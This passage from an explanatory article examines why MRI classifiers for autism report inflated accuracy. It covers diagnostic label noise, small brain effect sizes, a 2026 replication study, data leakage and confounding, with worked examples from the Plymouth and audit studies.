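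The formula also assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent of the clinicians', which a developer could reasonably dispute. Clinicians may share a bias, such as missing autism in girls or in people with a high IQ. If the scan carries information about sex or IQ, a classifier trained on these diagnoses can learn the same bias and repeat the clinicians' mistakes, so its measured accuracy can exceed r.

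This possibility could explain the high score, but it would not make the classifier as accurate as the score suggests. If 91.5% of diagnoses are right and a classifier agrees with 98% of them, it must reproduce at least three quarters of the clinicians' mistakes, and its true accuracy is at most 93.5%. A classifier can be better than the people who labelled its training data, because random mistakes partly cancel out over hundreds of cases, but nobody could show this by testing it against more labels of the same quality.

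### Better diagnoses to test against

One remedy is to have several clinicians diagnose each person. If three clinicians are each right 91.5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 98% of the time. Clinicians work from the same criteria and often the same notes, so the gain would be smaller.

Research teams usually combine sources of evidence instead. In *Design and Cohort Characteristics of the Social Spectrum Study*, one psychologist interviewed the parents of each referred child and another carried out the ADOS-2. Each judged whether the child met the criteria, and they then discussed the case until they agreed. Agreement with the joint diagnosis (kappa) was 0.81 for the interview and 0.70 for the ADOS-2. These values overstate the instruments' accuracy because the joint diagnosis was based on the same two assessments.

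A diagnosis made later can draw on information that no panel has on the day of the scan. A toddler's difficulties may become clear, or turn out to be a language delay. *Investigating the Predictive Validity of the Quantitative Checklist for Autism in Toddlers* followed children to 36 months, when a team with specialist experience based a diagnosis on test scores, parents' reports and its own observations. The team could overrule the cut-off on any one test. For infants and for people whose first assessment left doubt, a later diagnosis of this kind is the best available standard, as long as the team does not know the scan result.

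Follow-up would remove many random mistakes but not a bias shared by the earlier and later teams. It also takes years, and some families drop out. An easier alternative is to include only people whose diagnosis two teams agree on, but discarding the uncertain cases introduces spectrum bias.

### The dispute over the definition

Two clinicians can agree perfectly on a diagnosis even when the diagnostic category combines different conditions. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* gives the example of fever, which doctors can measure reliably although it does not identify a single disease.

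In 2026, Uta Frith, a psychologist at University College London who has studied autism since 1966, argued that this has happened to autism. She told the education magazine Tes that the spectrum had widened to the point of collapse (Amass, *Uta Frith*, 2026). That August, she set out her case in *Has Autism Spectrum Disorder Lost its Meaning Leading to Misdiagnosis?* (Frith, 2026), published in *Psychological Medicine*. The paper compares a 1966 survey that found autism in 4 children in 10,000 with a recent British estimate of 1 in 57. In Sweden, the share of autism cases with an intellectual disability fell from 55.8% in 2001 to 6.7% in 2020.

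Frith accepts that greater awareness might have revealed hidden cases, but she thinks it cannot explain why the rise in diagnoses is so uneven, with much of it among people diagnosed after childhood. She cites a genetic study in which people diagnosed early had more of the common gene variants linked to social difficulties and repetitive behaviour, while later diagnosis had a stronger genetic link with ADHD, depression and post-traumatic stress. She concludes that the two groups no longer share a common core, and that many people in the later group may have some other condition.

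Autistic writers and charities objected strongly. Andrew Hugill, an autistic professor, calls her view wrong in *The autism spectrum has not collapsed*, and Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Responding to Psychologist Uta Frith* (2026) defends the idea that autism cannot be quantified. The most specific reply is the National Autistic Society's *Our response to Professor Dame Uta Frith's new paper* (2026). It attributes the rise to awareness and warns that new subtypes could increase stigma and put people's support at risk. It also says clinicians gave up the old subtypes because they were inaccurate, which fits what Lord and colleagues found.

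The genetic findings are good evidence that early- and late-diagnosed groups differ on average, but weaker evidence that the later group is not autistic, because both groups could be autistic and differ in their other conditions. Frith herself notes that no objective biomarker exists to settle the question.

A classifier cannot settle it either, because it learns whatever definition the clinicians used. If the profession narrowed the definition, some participants' correct label would change from "autism" to "not autism" without any change in their brains, and developers would have to retrain and retest their tools. ABIDE would be an awkward dataset for testing Frith's proposal, because many of its autistic participants were diagnosed in childhood but very few had the intellectual disability once common in that group.

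### How small the brain differences are

The effect size d, also called Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary within a group. For example, if a region of cortex averages 2.70 mm thick in comparison participants and 2.73 mm in autistic people, and the standard deviation in each group is 0.15 mm, then d = 0.03 / 0.15 = 0.2.

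If the measurement follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread in both groups, d fixes the AUC. Pick one person at random from each group and subtract one value from the other. The result has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414, because the variation of both people contributes. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

AUC = Φ(d / 1.414)

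Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The table also gives the accuracy for two groups of equal size with the cut-off halfway between their averages, where accuracy is highest.

| d | AUC | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 66% |
| 1.19 | 0.80 | 72% |
| 1.66 | 0.88 | 80% |
| 2.7 | 0.97 | 91% |
| 4.1 | 0.998 | 98% |

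By convention, psychologists call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even a large effect misclassifies about a third of people.

In *The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery*, Loth, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) collected effect sizes from one influential meta-analysis in each area of autism research. For brain anatomy, the average d ranged from 0.13 for the volumes of structures deep in the brain to 0.21 for cortical thickness. In functional MRI studies of brain responses to rewards, it ranged from 0.025 to 0.42. The largest values, up to 1.1, came from psychological tests of understanding other people's thoughts, which don't use brain imaging.

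Loth and colleagues also simulated what such effect sizes mean for individuals. At a d of 0.2, 67% of autistic people fall within one standard deviation of the comparison group's average, compared with 68% of the comparison group. They note that researchers often treat 80% sensitivity with 80% specificity as acceptable for a diagnostic marker, which requires a d of 1.66, about eight times the value for cortical thickness. Yet more than 95% of the abstracts they searched left out the words "on average", so a reader could easily mistake a small average difference between groups for a feature of every autistic person.

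Differences of this size are not specific to autism. *Cross-disorder comparison of brain structures among 4836 individuals with mental disorders* used ordinary hospital scans from Denmark. Patients with mental disorders, taken together, had a smaller thalamus (d = 0.30), a smaller amygdala (d = 0.25) and a slightly thinner cortex (d = 0.18) than people without mental disorders.

A narrower definition of autism might make the differences larger. Loth reports that effect sizes in several areas of autism research fell by as much as 80% over 20 years, presumably in part because the participants became more varied. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, because early studies were small, and small studies are more likely to be published if they find something striking. A European project with 420 autistic participants tested the effect of a stricter definition directly by comparing those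 who met the ADOS and ADI cut-offs with those who did not. Using the stricter group raised effect sizes somewhat, but not drastically. The project did not test the narrower "prototypical" autism that some researchers favour, so that definition might still raise effect sizes more.

### The 2026 reproducibility study

A small average difference could still be useful if it appeared in the same places in every study. Trang Cao, Alex Fornito and colleagues at Monash University tested this in a July 2026 *Nature Neuroscience* paper. According to Monash University's *Monash study reveals decades of psychiatric brain imaging research has failed to replicate*, they pooled more than 6,000 scans from 25 studies at 59 sites, covering autism, schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder, major depression and bipolar disorder. They processed every scan the same way. For each site, they mapped the differences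 in cortical thickness or grey matter volume between the diagnosed and comparison groups in each brain region, then measured how similar each pair of sites' maps were.

The researchers also ran the method on Alzheimer's disease, which is known to shrink particular parts of the brain. The maps agreed well, so the method can find a consistent pattern when one exists. Agreement was much lower for all five psychiatric diagnoses. Barker (2026), in *Neuropsychiatric MRI brain signatures fail reproducibility test*, reports that differences in age, sex and scanner did not explain the inconsistency.

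Cao and colleagues then simulated larger studies. Once a study had more than about 200 participants, agreement for schizophrenia reached the level seen in Alzheimer's disease. Agreement for autism did not, though Barker notes that few of the available datasets had more than 150 people. Monash University states that disorders other than schizophrenia may need samples in the thousands, whereas studies have often had 50 participants or fewer.

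Fornito suggests that schizophrenia did better because its criteria are stricter, requiring, for example, a consistent pattern of symptoms for six months. In the DSM-5 field trials, however, clinicians agreed less on schizophrenia (kappa 0.46) than on autism (0.69). If strictness is the explanation, it must therefore work by selecting people whose brains are more alike rather than by making clinicians agree more.

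Small true differences would be enough to make sites agree poorly. Suppose the true d varies from region to region with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each site scans 25 autistic people and 25 others. Chance error in each region's d would be about 0.28, nearly three times the real variation, and the expected correlation between two sites' maps would be only 0.11. With 1,000 people in each group, it would be 0.83. The 2026 result is therefore strong evidence that any anatomical pattern in autism is too faint for a study of the usual size to find reliably, but it does not prove that there is no pattern.

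The study applies less directly to classifiers because it looked at anatomy, while most autism classifiers use resting-state functional scans. It also compared average maps one region at a time, while a classifier combines regions. Barker reports that the Monash team plans to examine patterns across the whole brain next.

### Can small differences add up?

Developers can reasonably reply that nobody proposes to diagnose autism from one measurement, and that a functional scan provides thousands of connections. Loth and colleagues acknowledge that features with small effects can have a large effect together. If k measurements are independent and each has the same effect size d, the best combination of them has an effect size of d√k. With a d of 0.2, it would take 36 measurements to reach 1.2 and an AUC of 0.80, and 69 to reach 1.66.

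Brain measurements partly repeat one another, because someone with a thick cortex in one region tends to have a thick cortex in others. If each measurement had an effect size of 0.2, all the differences were in the same direction, and every pair of measurements had a correlation of 0.1, the combined effect size could never exceed 0.2 / √0.1 = 0.63, and the AUC could not exceed 0.67, however many measurements were used. This is not a general limit, since real correlations are less uniform and can even help when differences are in opposite directions, but it shows that the number of measurements is a poor guide to how much information they contain.

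A classifier also has to learn which measurements matter. In a hypothetical example, 36 of the 6,670 connections in a typical scan each have a d of 0.2, the rest are pure noise, and all are independent. A researcher with 450 people in each group weights each connection by the group difference in the training data. The useful connections get roughly the right weights, but the 6,634 useless ones also get small accidental weights, and their combined noise outweighs the signal. The AUC on new people would be about 0.57. With a hundred times as many participants, it would be 0.78. Better methods, such as penalties on large weights, recover some of the loss, but more participants would help with any method.

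Results suggest that the differences add up to some extent. For example, Zeevi and colleagues' combined model had an AUC of 0.68, which corresponds to a d of 0.66. This is about three times the average difference in cortical thickness, but it is still well below 1.66, and the model did not use scans alone.

### More than one kind of autistic brain

The average difference between the groups can also be small because autistic people differ from the comparison group in opposite directions. If half of them had unusually strong connectivity in some network and half unusually weak, their average could equal the comparison group's. A linear classifier would learn nothing from that network, while a classifier that measured distance from the average might do well.

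Pagani, Zerbi and colleagues (2026), in *Autism subtypes identified using cross-species functional connectivity analyses*, first looked for such a split in mice. They scanned 20 kinds of mice, most with a genetic change linked to autism, and compared each with ordinary mice. Connectivity was mainly reduced in 11 kinds and mainly increased in 9. The genes associated with reduced connectivity were mostly involved in synapses, the junctions between neurons, while those associated with increased connectivity were linked to the immune system and to the control of other genes.

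They then analyzed functional scans of 940 autistic people and 1,036 comparison participants aged 5 to 30, nearly all from ABIDE. They took the brain regions most affected in each group of mice and looked for autistic people whose connectivity in the matching human regions was more than one standard deviation below or above the comparison average. Of the autistic people, 7.9% fell into a low-connectivity subtype and 17.2% into a high-connectivity subtype, 25.1% in all. When they split the data in advance into a larger and a smaller part, both subtypes appeared in each part with similar brain maps. Genes active in the affected regions were again linked to synapses for the low subtype and to the immune system for the high one. People in the high subtype also scored slightly higher on autism severity, at 7.1 out of 10 against 6.1.

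The match between mice and people is the most persuasive part of this work, since chance would not readily produce the same pairing of connectivity and biology in two species. The subtypes are less convincing as a way of telling who is autistic, because Pagani and colleagues sorted only the autistic participants. In any normal distribution, about 16% of people lie more than one standard deviation above the average and another 16% lie as far below it. Up to 16% of comparison participants might therefore have passed each cut-off too, so the 25.1% figure does not show that these patterns are more common in autism. The replication was also easier than one at new sites would be, because both parts of the data came from the same collections.

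Other researchers raised further doubts in The Transmitter's *Too much or too little brain synchrony may underlie autism subtypes*. Amanda Buch, whose team found four subtypes in 2023, said that most clustering methods always find clusters, and she wanted to see whether other methods would find the same two subtypes. Kaustubh Supekar pointed out that some children with high connectivity have low connectivity when they are older, so a subtype might describe a stage of development instead of a kind of person. Loth reviewed earlier attempts to divide autism by genes, brain measurements or cognitive tests and found that none had produced a validated diagnostic subgroup.

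A test for the two subtypes would detect only 25.1% of autistic people. Even if no comparison participant showed either subtype's pattern, which would give the test a specificity of 100%, its balanced accuracy would be about 63%. Pagani and colleagues do not propose a diagnostic test, and they write that the subtypes need substantial further validation before they could inform clinical work. The subtypes are more likely to be useful for choosing treatments. Loth and colleagues argue that a marker found in only 5 to 10% of autistic people could be worth having if it predicted how they would develop or which treatment would help them.

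## Data leakage and confounding: why some studies report 98% accuracy

Classifiers that rely on small brain differences should be only modestly accurate, and most published ones are. Schielen and colleagues pooled 159 experiments from 134 studies published between 2018 and 2022. They found a sensitivity of 76.0% and a specificity of 75.7%, so the typical classifier misclassifies about one person in four. A few studies report almost no mistakes, including a 2025 study by a team in Plymouth, England, that reported 98.2% accuracy on scans from ABIDE.

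A model can score well for reasons that have little to do with autism. One is data leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model, or influences the choice of model, before the test. Another is confounding, in which the autistic and comparison groups differ in something besides autism, such as how much they moved in the scanner, and the model uses that difference. Accuracy gained from leakage disappears when the model is tested on new people, but accuracy gained from confounding can persist if the new groups differ in the same way.

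### How far to trust the average

The pooled figures look more precise than they are. Their 95% confidence intervals are less than four percentage points wide, but the calculation treats the 159 experiments as independent. Schielen and colleagues estimate that the experiments involved only about 4,982 different people in total. They also raised the average by using the most accurate result when a paper gave several for one dataset without singling one out. They rated each study with a standard checklist for bias in diagnostic research, but most papers left out information needed to complete it, and only two of the 134 studies had no unclear ratings.

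Larger studies tended to report lower accuracy, even though a model that learns from more people should do at least as well. Experiments at a single site also did better (79.1% sensitivity and 80.0% specificity) than those that combined sites (74.7% and 74.2%). Schielen and colleagues think larger studies did worse mainly because their samples usually come from many hospitals and scanners, and this variety makes the task harder. In support of this, they found no significant link between sample size and accuracy among the single-site experiments.

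In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (2019), Vabalas and colleagues found that smaller autism studies reported higher accuracy. Leakage and selective publication could each produce this pattern, since both inflate reported accuracy most in small studies. The team used simulations to look for the cause. Ordinary cross-validation gave inflated accuracy when they chose measurements or settings using the pooled training and test data, and choosing measurements this way inflated it much more than choosing settings did.

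Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, tried to remove the inflation statistically. They assumed that the accuracy researchers obtain with n participants follows this formula:

accuracy = A + αnᵝ + ζ/√n + chance error

Both α and β are negative, so the first two terms rise towards a limit, A, as studies grow. The term ζ/√n is the inflation from fitting a model too closely to its test data, and it shrinks with study size. Saidi and colleagues also assumed that a result gets published only if it exceeds some threshold. For autism and brain imaging, they estimated a limit of 87% (95% confidence interval 80 to 93%). A later study of 1,026 people reached only 75%. Saidi and colleagues suggest that better models might close the gap, but their correction may also have left some of the inflation in place.

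Schielen and colleagues conclude that MRI diagnosis is not yet ready for the clinic but shows potential. They cite a proposed minimum of 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity for clinical use, and describe the single-site results as very near it. However, a single-site result shows only how well a model separates one centre's autistic volunteers from its healthy ones, on one scanner. They mention that hospitals could avoid differences between scanners by developing their own local tools, but each would need its own large set of scans from people with reliable diagnoses.

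### The Plymouth study

Vidya, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data*, used the resting-state scans in ABIDE I. They included only people whose head moved by an average of 0.2 mm or less between consecutive images, which left 408 autistic and 476 comparison participants from 17 sites. They calculated the usual 6,670 correlations, one for every pair of 116 brain regions.

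Vidya and colleagues report that earlier neural networks using all these connections reached at most 66.8% accuracy, which they attribute to too many measurements and too few people. They cut the list to 1,000 connections using recursive feature elimination. This method trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups, discards the connections that contribute least, and repeats until 1,000 remain, so the participants' diagnoses determine which connections are kept.

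The 1,000 connections then go into a neural network. The network first learns, without using the diagnoses, to compress the 1,000 numbers to 500 and then to 100 in a way that lets it reconstruct them. It then learns to classify people from the compressed version.

Vidya and colleagues tested the network with fivefold cross-validation. In each round they used 64% of the participants for training, 16% to monitor the training and 20% for the test. Average accuracy was 98.2%, or about 16 mistakes among 884 people. This was the best result from four versions of the ABIDE data, each cleaned by different software. The other three gave 97.6%, 97.2% and 93.1%. The team did not hold out a whole site or test the network on a second dataset.

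The University of Plymouth's *AI model offers accurate and explainable insights to support autism assessment* reported accuracy of "up to 98%" and said the model could support clinicians. In the paper, Vidya and colleagues call their findings preliminary until they are validated in more representative and more recent datasets.

How far the 98.2% accuracy can be trusted depends on when Vidya and colleagues cut the connections from 6,670 to 1,000. If they repeated the cut in every round of cross-validation, using only that round's training participants, this part of the test is sound. If they made the cut once, on all 884 people, the test participants' own diagnoses helped choose the connections that the network later used to classify them. Vidya and colleagues describe the cut as part of preparing the data, before they describe the cross-validation, and do not say whether they repeated it.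 This omission does not prove leakage. There appears to be no published correction or reply that settles the question, but the paper gives the address of a public code repository, so other researchers can check.

### 98% accuracy from random numbers

An invented dataset shows why the order of these steps matters. Suppose there are 408 "autistic" and 476 "comparison" people, as in the Plymouth study, but each person's 6,670 connections are random numbers unrelated to the diagnosis. No classifier could do better than guessing on new people. A researcher who uses the whole dataset to choose connections could still report 98% accuracy, as follows.

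1. The two groups' averages differ slightly on every connection by chance. The standard error of the difference is √(1/408 + 1/476) = 0.067 standard deviations.
2. The researcher keeps the 1,000 connections with the largest differences in either direction, which is the top 15%. These all lie more than 1.44 standard errors from zero, and on average 1.89 standard errors. The average effect size is therefore 1.89 × 0.067, or about d = 0.13.
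3. The researcher adds up each person's 1,000 numbers, after reversing the sign of those that were lower in the autistic group. Independent measurements with equal effects combine to d√k, so the total has an effect size of about 0.127 × √1,000 = 4.0.
4. With a cut-off halfway between the groups, the accuracy is Φ(4.0 / 2), or about 98%.

Cross-validation after step 2 does not reveal the problem. If the researcher splits the 884 people into five parts and uses only four to set the signs and the cut-off, the measured accuracy stays at about 98%. This is because the researcher also used data from the fifth part to choose the connections, so those data contain the same accidental differences. If the researcher instead chooses a new set of 1,000 connections in every round, using only the training participants, the accidental differences do not carry over to the test participants and the accuracy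 falls to 50%.

The size of the illusion depends on the number of people. This table repeats the calculation for datasets with two equal groups, except for the 884 people above:

| People | Average d of the chosen connections | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.27 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 884 | 0.13 | 98% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 91% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 72% | 50% |

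The example assumes that the connections are independent and normally distributed, and uses a simple vote instead of recursive feature elimination and a neural network. Real connections are correlated, which can greatly weaken the effect. If the 1,000 chosen connections had an average correlation of just 0.01 after the sign changes, the combined effect size would fall from 4.0 to 1.2 and the measured accuracy to 73%. On the other hand, real scans contain some information about autism, and recursive feature elimination can exploit chance patterns across many connections that a simple ranking would miss. The calculation therefore shows that this mistake can produce 98% accuracy, but not that it did so in Plymouth.

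Researchers could test directly for leakage by shuffling the diagnoses at random among the 884 people and rerunning everything, including the choice of connections. Accuracy would fall to about 50% if the pipeline were sound, but stay well above that if it leaked. Vidya and colleagues report that their training, cross-validation and analysis of brain regions together took about two hours on a desktop computer, so this check would take little computing time.

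### Leakage in real scans

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, deliberately introduced several kinds of leakage into analyses of real functional brain scans. They used four datasets of roughly 400 to 8,000 people each to predict age, attention problems and performance on a reasoning test, and measured success as the correlation between predicted and actual values. None of the analyses concerned autism.

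In one of the smaller datasets, the correlation for attention problems was 0.01 when the researchers chose the connections using only the training participants and 0.48 when they used all participants. Leakage made a failed prediction look useful. It raised the correlation for reasoning from 0.30 to 0.47, but the correlation for age, which the scans already predicted well, only from 0.80 to 0.83. Leakage inflates results more when the real signal is weaker, so predictions based on weak signals, like those in autism, are especially vulnerable. The largest dataset was the least affected, as the table above would suggest.

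If attention problems were a yes-or-no diagnosis that applied to half the people, a correlation of 0.48 would correspond to an effect size of about 1.1 and an accuracy of about 71%, far above 50% but well below 98%. The two cases are not directly comparable, because Rosenblatt and colleagues kept 5% of the connections and used a linear model, whereas Vidya and colleagues kept 15% and used a neural network. Still, the result suggests that leakage has a smaller effect in real, correlated connections than in random numbers.

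Some kinds of leakage had little effect. Correcting for site differences using the whole dataset, instead of the training data alone, changed the correlations by no more than 0.01. Adjusting for other participant characteristics in the same way made predictions slightly worse. Readers therefore need to know the kind of leakage and the size of the dataset before dismissing a paper's result because of leakage.

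Duplicated participants were a serious problem. When Rosenblatt and colleagues repeated 20% of the participants in the dataset, so that some people were in both the training and test data, the correlation between predicted and actual attention problems rose by 0.28.

*Identifiability in Functional Connectivity May Unintentionally Inflate Prediction Results* (Orlichenko, Qu and colleagues, 2023) explains why some studies report such high accuracy. A person's functional connectivity is almost like a fingerprint. In a collection of 3,843 scans, the closest match to a scan was another scan of the same person 62.5% of the time, and extra processing raised this to 97.3%. A model can therefore identify someone from its training data and reproduce their diagnosis. In a dataset of 66 women, half of them with fibromyalgia, putting one scan of each person in the training set and another in the test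 set raised accuracy from 61% to 86%.

Leakage can happen even when each person has only one scan, because some researchers cut scans into shorter pieces to get more training examples. When Orlichenko and colleagues did this with a schizophrenia dataset and allowed pieces of the same scan into both the training and test sets, accuracy rose from 78% to 89%. The Plymouth study had one set of connections per person, so this kind of leakage does not explain its result.

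### An audit of a 99.9% result

In October 2026, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, took apart a pipeline that had reported 99.9% accuracy. It combined ABIDE scans with two datasets of autism screening questionnaires. They reproduced the reported figure from the pipeline's code, identified five leaks and closed them in stages:

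| Stage | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pipeline as reported | 99.9% |
| Remove the two questionnaire datasets | 63.7% |
| Use the model's real predictions, and stop choosing the model on the test site | 55.7% |
| Refit the step that combines models without the test site, and report the best remaining system | 64.6% |
| Correct for differences between sites without using the test site | 63.2% |

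Nearly all of the fall came from the questionnaires. Each record contained a person's answers to ten questions and an autism label that depended only on their total score. Across all 1,758 records, every toddler who scored at least 4 points and every adult who scored at least 7 was labelled "autism". A model given the answers only had to learn to add them up. Studies that use only scans do not have this problem, so the audit is not evidence that their accuracy would fall by 36 points.

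The next stage fixed two leaks. One part of the pipeline had generated random numbers based on the true diagnosis and used them as predictions. Another had kept whichever version of the neural network did best on the test site. Without these leaks, the network gave almost everyone the same answer. Accuracy rose at the following stage only because Ubaida and colleagues switched to a better system that combined a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, with information such as age and sex.

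When the researchers held out whole sites and removed every leak, the support vector machine had an AUC of 0.679 using scans alone, and a repaired neural network had 0.648. In a separate experiment, a network trained on half the people memorised enough to be 30.5 percentage points more accurate on that half than on the other. An outsider with access to the network's outputs could identify who had been in its training data (AUC 0.71) more accurately than the network could classify people it had not seen as autistic or not (AUC 0.61).

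The audit covers one pipeline, but its repaired models can usefully be compared with the Plymouth study. Both teams used ABIDE I and the same atlas of 116 regions, and one of the four versions of the data that Vidya and colleagues tested was cleaned with the same software that Ubaida and colleagues used. On that version, the Plymouth network was 97.6% accurate, while the audit's support vector machine had a balanced accuracy of 63.4%. The audit was a harder test because it held out whole sites. Its participants were also not exactly the same people, and its support vector machine used only the strongest quarter of the connections, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 34 points.

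### Head movement

Even without data leakage, a classifier could be detecting something that happens to accompany autism in the dataset, and head movement is an obvious candidate. If Vidya and colleagues excluded people only for moving too much, their limit removed 24% of the 539 autistic participants in ABIDE I and 17% of the 573 comparison participants.

Movement also changes functional connectivity. Power and colleagues showed in 2012 that it tends to strengthen correlations between neighbouring regions and weaken those between distant ones. Researchers have often described the same pattern as a feature of autism, as Vidya and colleagues do in their introduction. A classifier that detected movement in the scanner could therefore appear to have detected a known characteristic of the autistic brain.

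The Plymouth results give some evidence that the network did not rely mainly on movement. If it had, accuracy should have fallen when Vidya and colleagues excluded the people who moved most, but it rose from 91% to 98.2%. They attribute the rise to cleaner data, and the study's preprint, *Explainable AI for Autism Diagnosis* (Vidya, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), reports that everyone the network misclassified had moved a lot. Leakage could also account for a small part of the rise, because it inflates accuracy more when there are fewer people. In the example with random numbers, reducing the dataset from 1,112 people to 884 raises the measured accuracy from 96% to 98%.

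Excluding people who move too much during the scan reduces confounding but limits the tool's use. A clinic that applied the same limit would have no result for perhaps a quarter of the autistic people it scanned, and movement is likely to be a bigger problem in young children and people with an intellectual disability.

Ubaida and colleagues measured how much a model could learn from such differences without using the scans' connectivity. Their model used only age, sex, three IQ scores, handedness, head movement and whether the person's eyes were open, and had an AUC of 0.615, not far below the 0.679 they obtained from connectivity. If the two sources had been independent, combining them should have given an AUC of about 0.71, but it gave 0.682. The most likely reason is that they overlap, so part of what the connectivity model detected may have been age, sex, IQ or movement.

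### Differences between sites

Every scanner and scanning protocol leaves traces in the images, and sites recruit different proportions of autistic people. A model could therefore learn to recognise the site and predict whichever diagnosis is more common there. Harmonisation, which statistically corrects for scanner and protocol differences, is meant to prevent this. In the Plymouth dataset, a model that identified every site perfectly and predicted from site alone would be right for only 499 of the 884 people (56%), because most sites have similar numbers of autistic and comparison participants.

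A subtler problem is a difference between the groups that exists at only one site. *Brain imaging do-over offers clues to field's replication problem*, in The Transmitter, describes one that Nicolas Traut and Roberto Toro of the Institut Pasteur in Paris came across during a replication attempt. Two previous studies had reported that autistic people differ in the contrast between grey matter, which contains the bodies of neurons, and white matter, which contains their fibres. Toro's team also found a significant difference in structural scans of 636 autistic and 839 comparison participants from 26 ABIDE sites.

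Traut then discovered that the whole effect came from scans made at New York University, the largest contributor to ABIDE. When the team left out that site, the difference disappeared. Their preprint, *No evidence for differences in contrast of the grey-white matter boundary*, also reports no difference among 453 autistic and 311 non-autistic people in EU-AIMS, a separate European project.

Toro suggests that the New York site may have regularly scanned one group before the other, so a slow drift in the scanner's signal looked like a difference between autistic and non-autistic people. Adriana Di Martino, the director of ABIDE, told The Transmitter that the difference might be real, since autism varies so much that smaller datasets could have missed it. Mallar Chakravarty, who led one of the two earlier studies, said his team may have used different ABIDE participants and had strict quality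 control. The European result makes Di Martino's explanation less likely, because a sample of 764 people had a good chance of revealing even a small effect (d = 0.2).

This analysis compared group averages, but a classifier trained on the same scans could have used the New York difference. In ordinary cross-validation, people from each site appear in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can use a quirk of one site to score higher. The effect on overall accuracy is limited. New York University supplied 171 of the 884 people in the Plymouth study, and a model that was always right about them and guessed about everyone else would be right only about 60% of the time. But a few extra percentage points can decide which of two published methods looks better.

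Testing a classifier on sites left out of its training removes the advantage it gets from site-specific quirks in the scans, but not confounding that all sites share. If autistic people move more than comparison participants at every site, a classifier that detects movement will still pass the test. Shuffling the diagnoses would not reveal this confounding either, because it breaks the link between diagnosis and movement along with the link between diagnosis and brain. To rule out movement as the explanation, researchers need to compare groups that moved equally or show that the classifier works equally well among people who moved the same amount.

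### Familiar brain regions as evidence

Vidya and colleagues also argue that their network learned real features of autism instead of quirks of the dataset. They identified the brain regions it relied on most and found that other research had already linked those regions to autism.

Vidya and colleagues used explanation methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. Different methods can give different answers, so they compared seven. For each one, they set the connections it ranked highest to zero, retrained the network and measured how far accuracy fell. Accuracy fell most with integrated gradients, which tracks how the output changes as the inputs move from a neutral starting point to their actual values. They then ranked brain regions by how often each appeared among the most important connections and how much weight those connections had. The region around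 the calcarine sulcus, a fold in the primary visual cortex at the back of the brain, came first in all three versions of the data they analysed. An independent genetic study had found some of the strongest abnormalities in autism in the same area.

The retraining test is a sensible way to find out which connections the network depends on, but it does not show why those connections differ between the groups. It would work just as well on the random numbers described above, because removing the connections with the largest accidental differences would reduce accuracy the most. Agreement between the three versions of the data is also weak evidence, because they all came from the same scans. An accidental difference, or one due to movement, would probably appear in all of them.

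Some region always ranks first, even in random data. If a researcher chooses 1,000 of the 6,670 connections at random, a typical region will have about 17 of them and the top region about 27. The more regions earlier studies have linked to autism, the more likely the top region is to be one of them. Vidya and colleagues list the frontal and temporal cortex, the amygdala, the cerebellum, the primary sensory cortex and two large brain networks, which together cover much of the brain. They also attribute the lower ranking of frontal areas to participants resting rather than performing a task that required planning. With this much flexibility, almost any ranking could have seemed to confirm the network.

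A stricter version of the argument gives mild evidence in the network's favour. About 10 of the 116 regions lie in or next to the primary visual cortex. If only these counted as a match with the genetic study, a random ranking would put one of them first about one time in twelve. The evidence would be stronger if Vidya and colleagues had named the region before looking at the results.

Even a real difference in the visual cortex could have causes other than autism. Opening or closing the eyes changes activity there, and ABIDE sites differed in which they told participants to do. If autistic participants closed their eyes or fell asleep more often, a classifier could use the resulting difference in activity. An earlier visual finding also did not hold up. *Increased contrast of the grey-white matter boundary* (Fouquet, Traut and colleagues) reported differences in the motor, visual and auditory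 areas of autistic people, but further work by Toro's team found no evidence of a difference in contrast.

Leakage can distort the brain maps derived from a model as well as its accuracy. When Rosenblatt and colleagues selected connections using all participants, including those in the test set, the resulting models' weights correlated with those of properly trained models at only 0.39 to 0.72, depending on the dataset and what was being predicted. Orlichenko and colleagues warn that brain regions published alongside inflated results may mislead later researchers. They also think that inflated accuracies of 95% in the literature may discourage others from publishing honest results of 70 to 80%. If several flawed studies of the same ABIDE scans point to the visual cortex, the next study to do so will seem to have strong independent support.

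## External validation: accuracy at sites that supplied no training data

The Plymouth researchers trained their network on some people in ABIDE and tested it on others. A hospital would use a finished classifier with its own scanner and patients, without the developers there to adjust it. Researchers can imitate that situation in several ways, some much closer to it than others.

### Four grades of test

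| Test | What the test people share with the training data | What good accuracy would show |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Scanners, recruitment, and researchers who know the dataset well | The pattern holds for other people in the same dataset |
| Leave-one-site-out | The dataset's general style of recruitment, and researchers who know it well | The pattern also holds on an unfamiliar scanner |
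| Locked second dataset | Usually, separately recruited autistic people and healthy volunteers | The finished classifier works elsewhere without adjustment |
| New patients, scanned prospectively | Only the diagnostic criteria | The classifier is accurate for the people it is meant for |

A classifier is locked when its developers fix everything, including the image cleaning, the list of connections, the weights and the cut-off, before they see the test data. In a prospective test, researchers enrol patients as they arrive for assessment and record the classifier's output before anyone makes a diagnosis. None of the studies below includes a prospective test on patients referred for an autism assessment.

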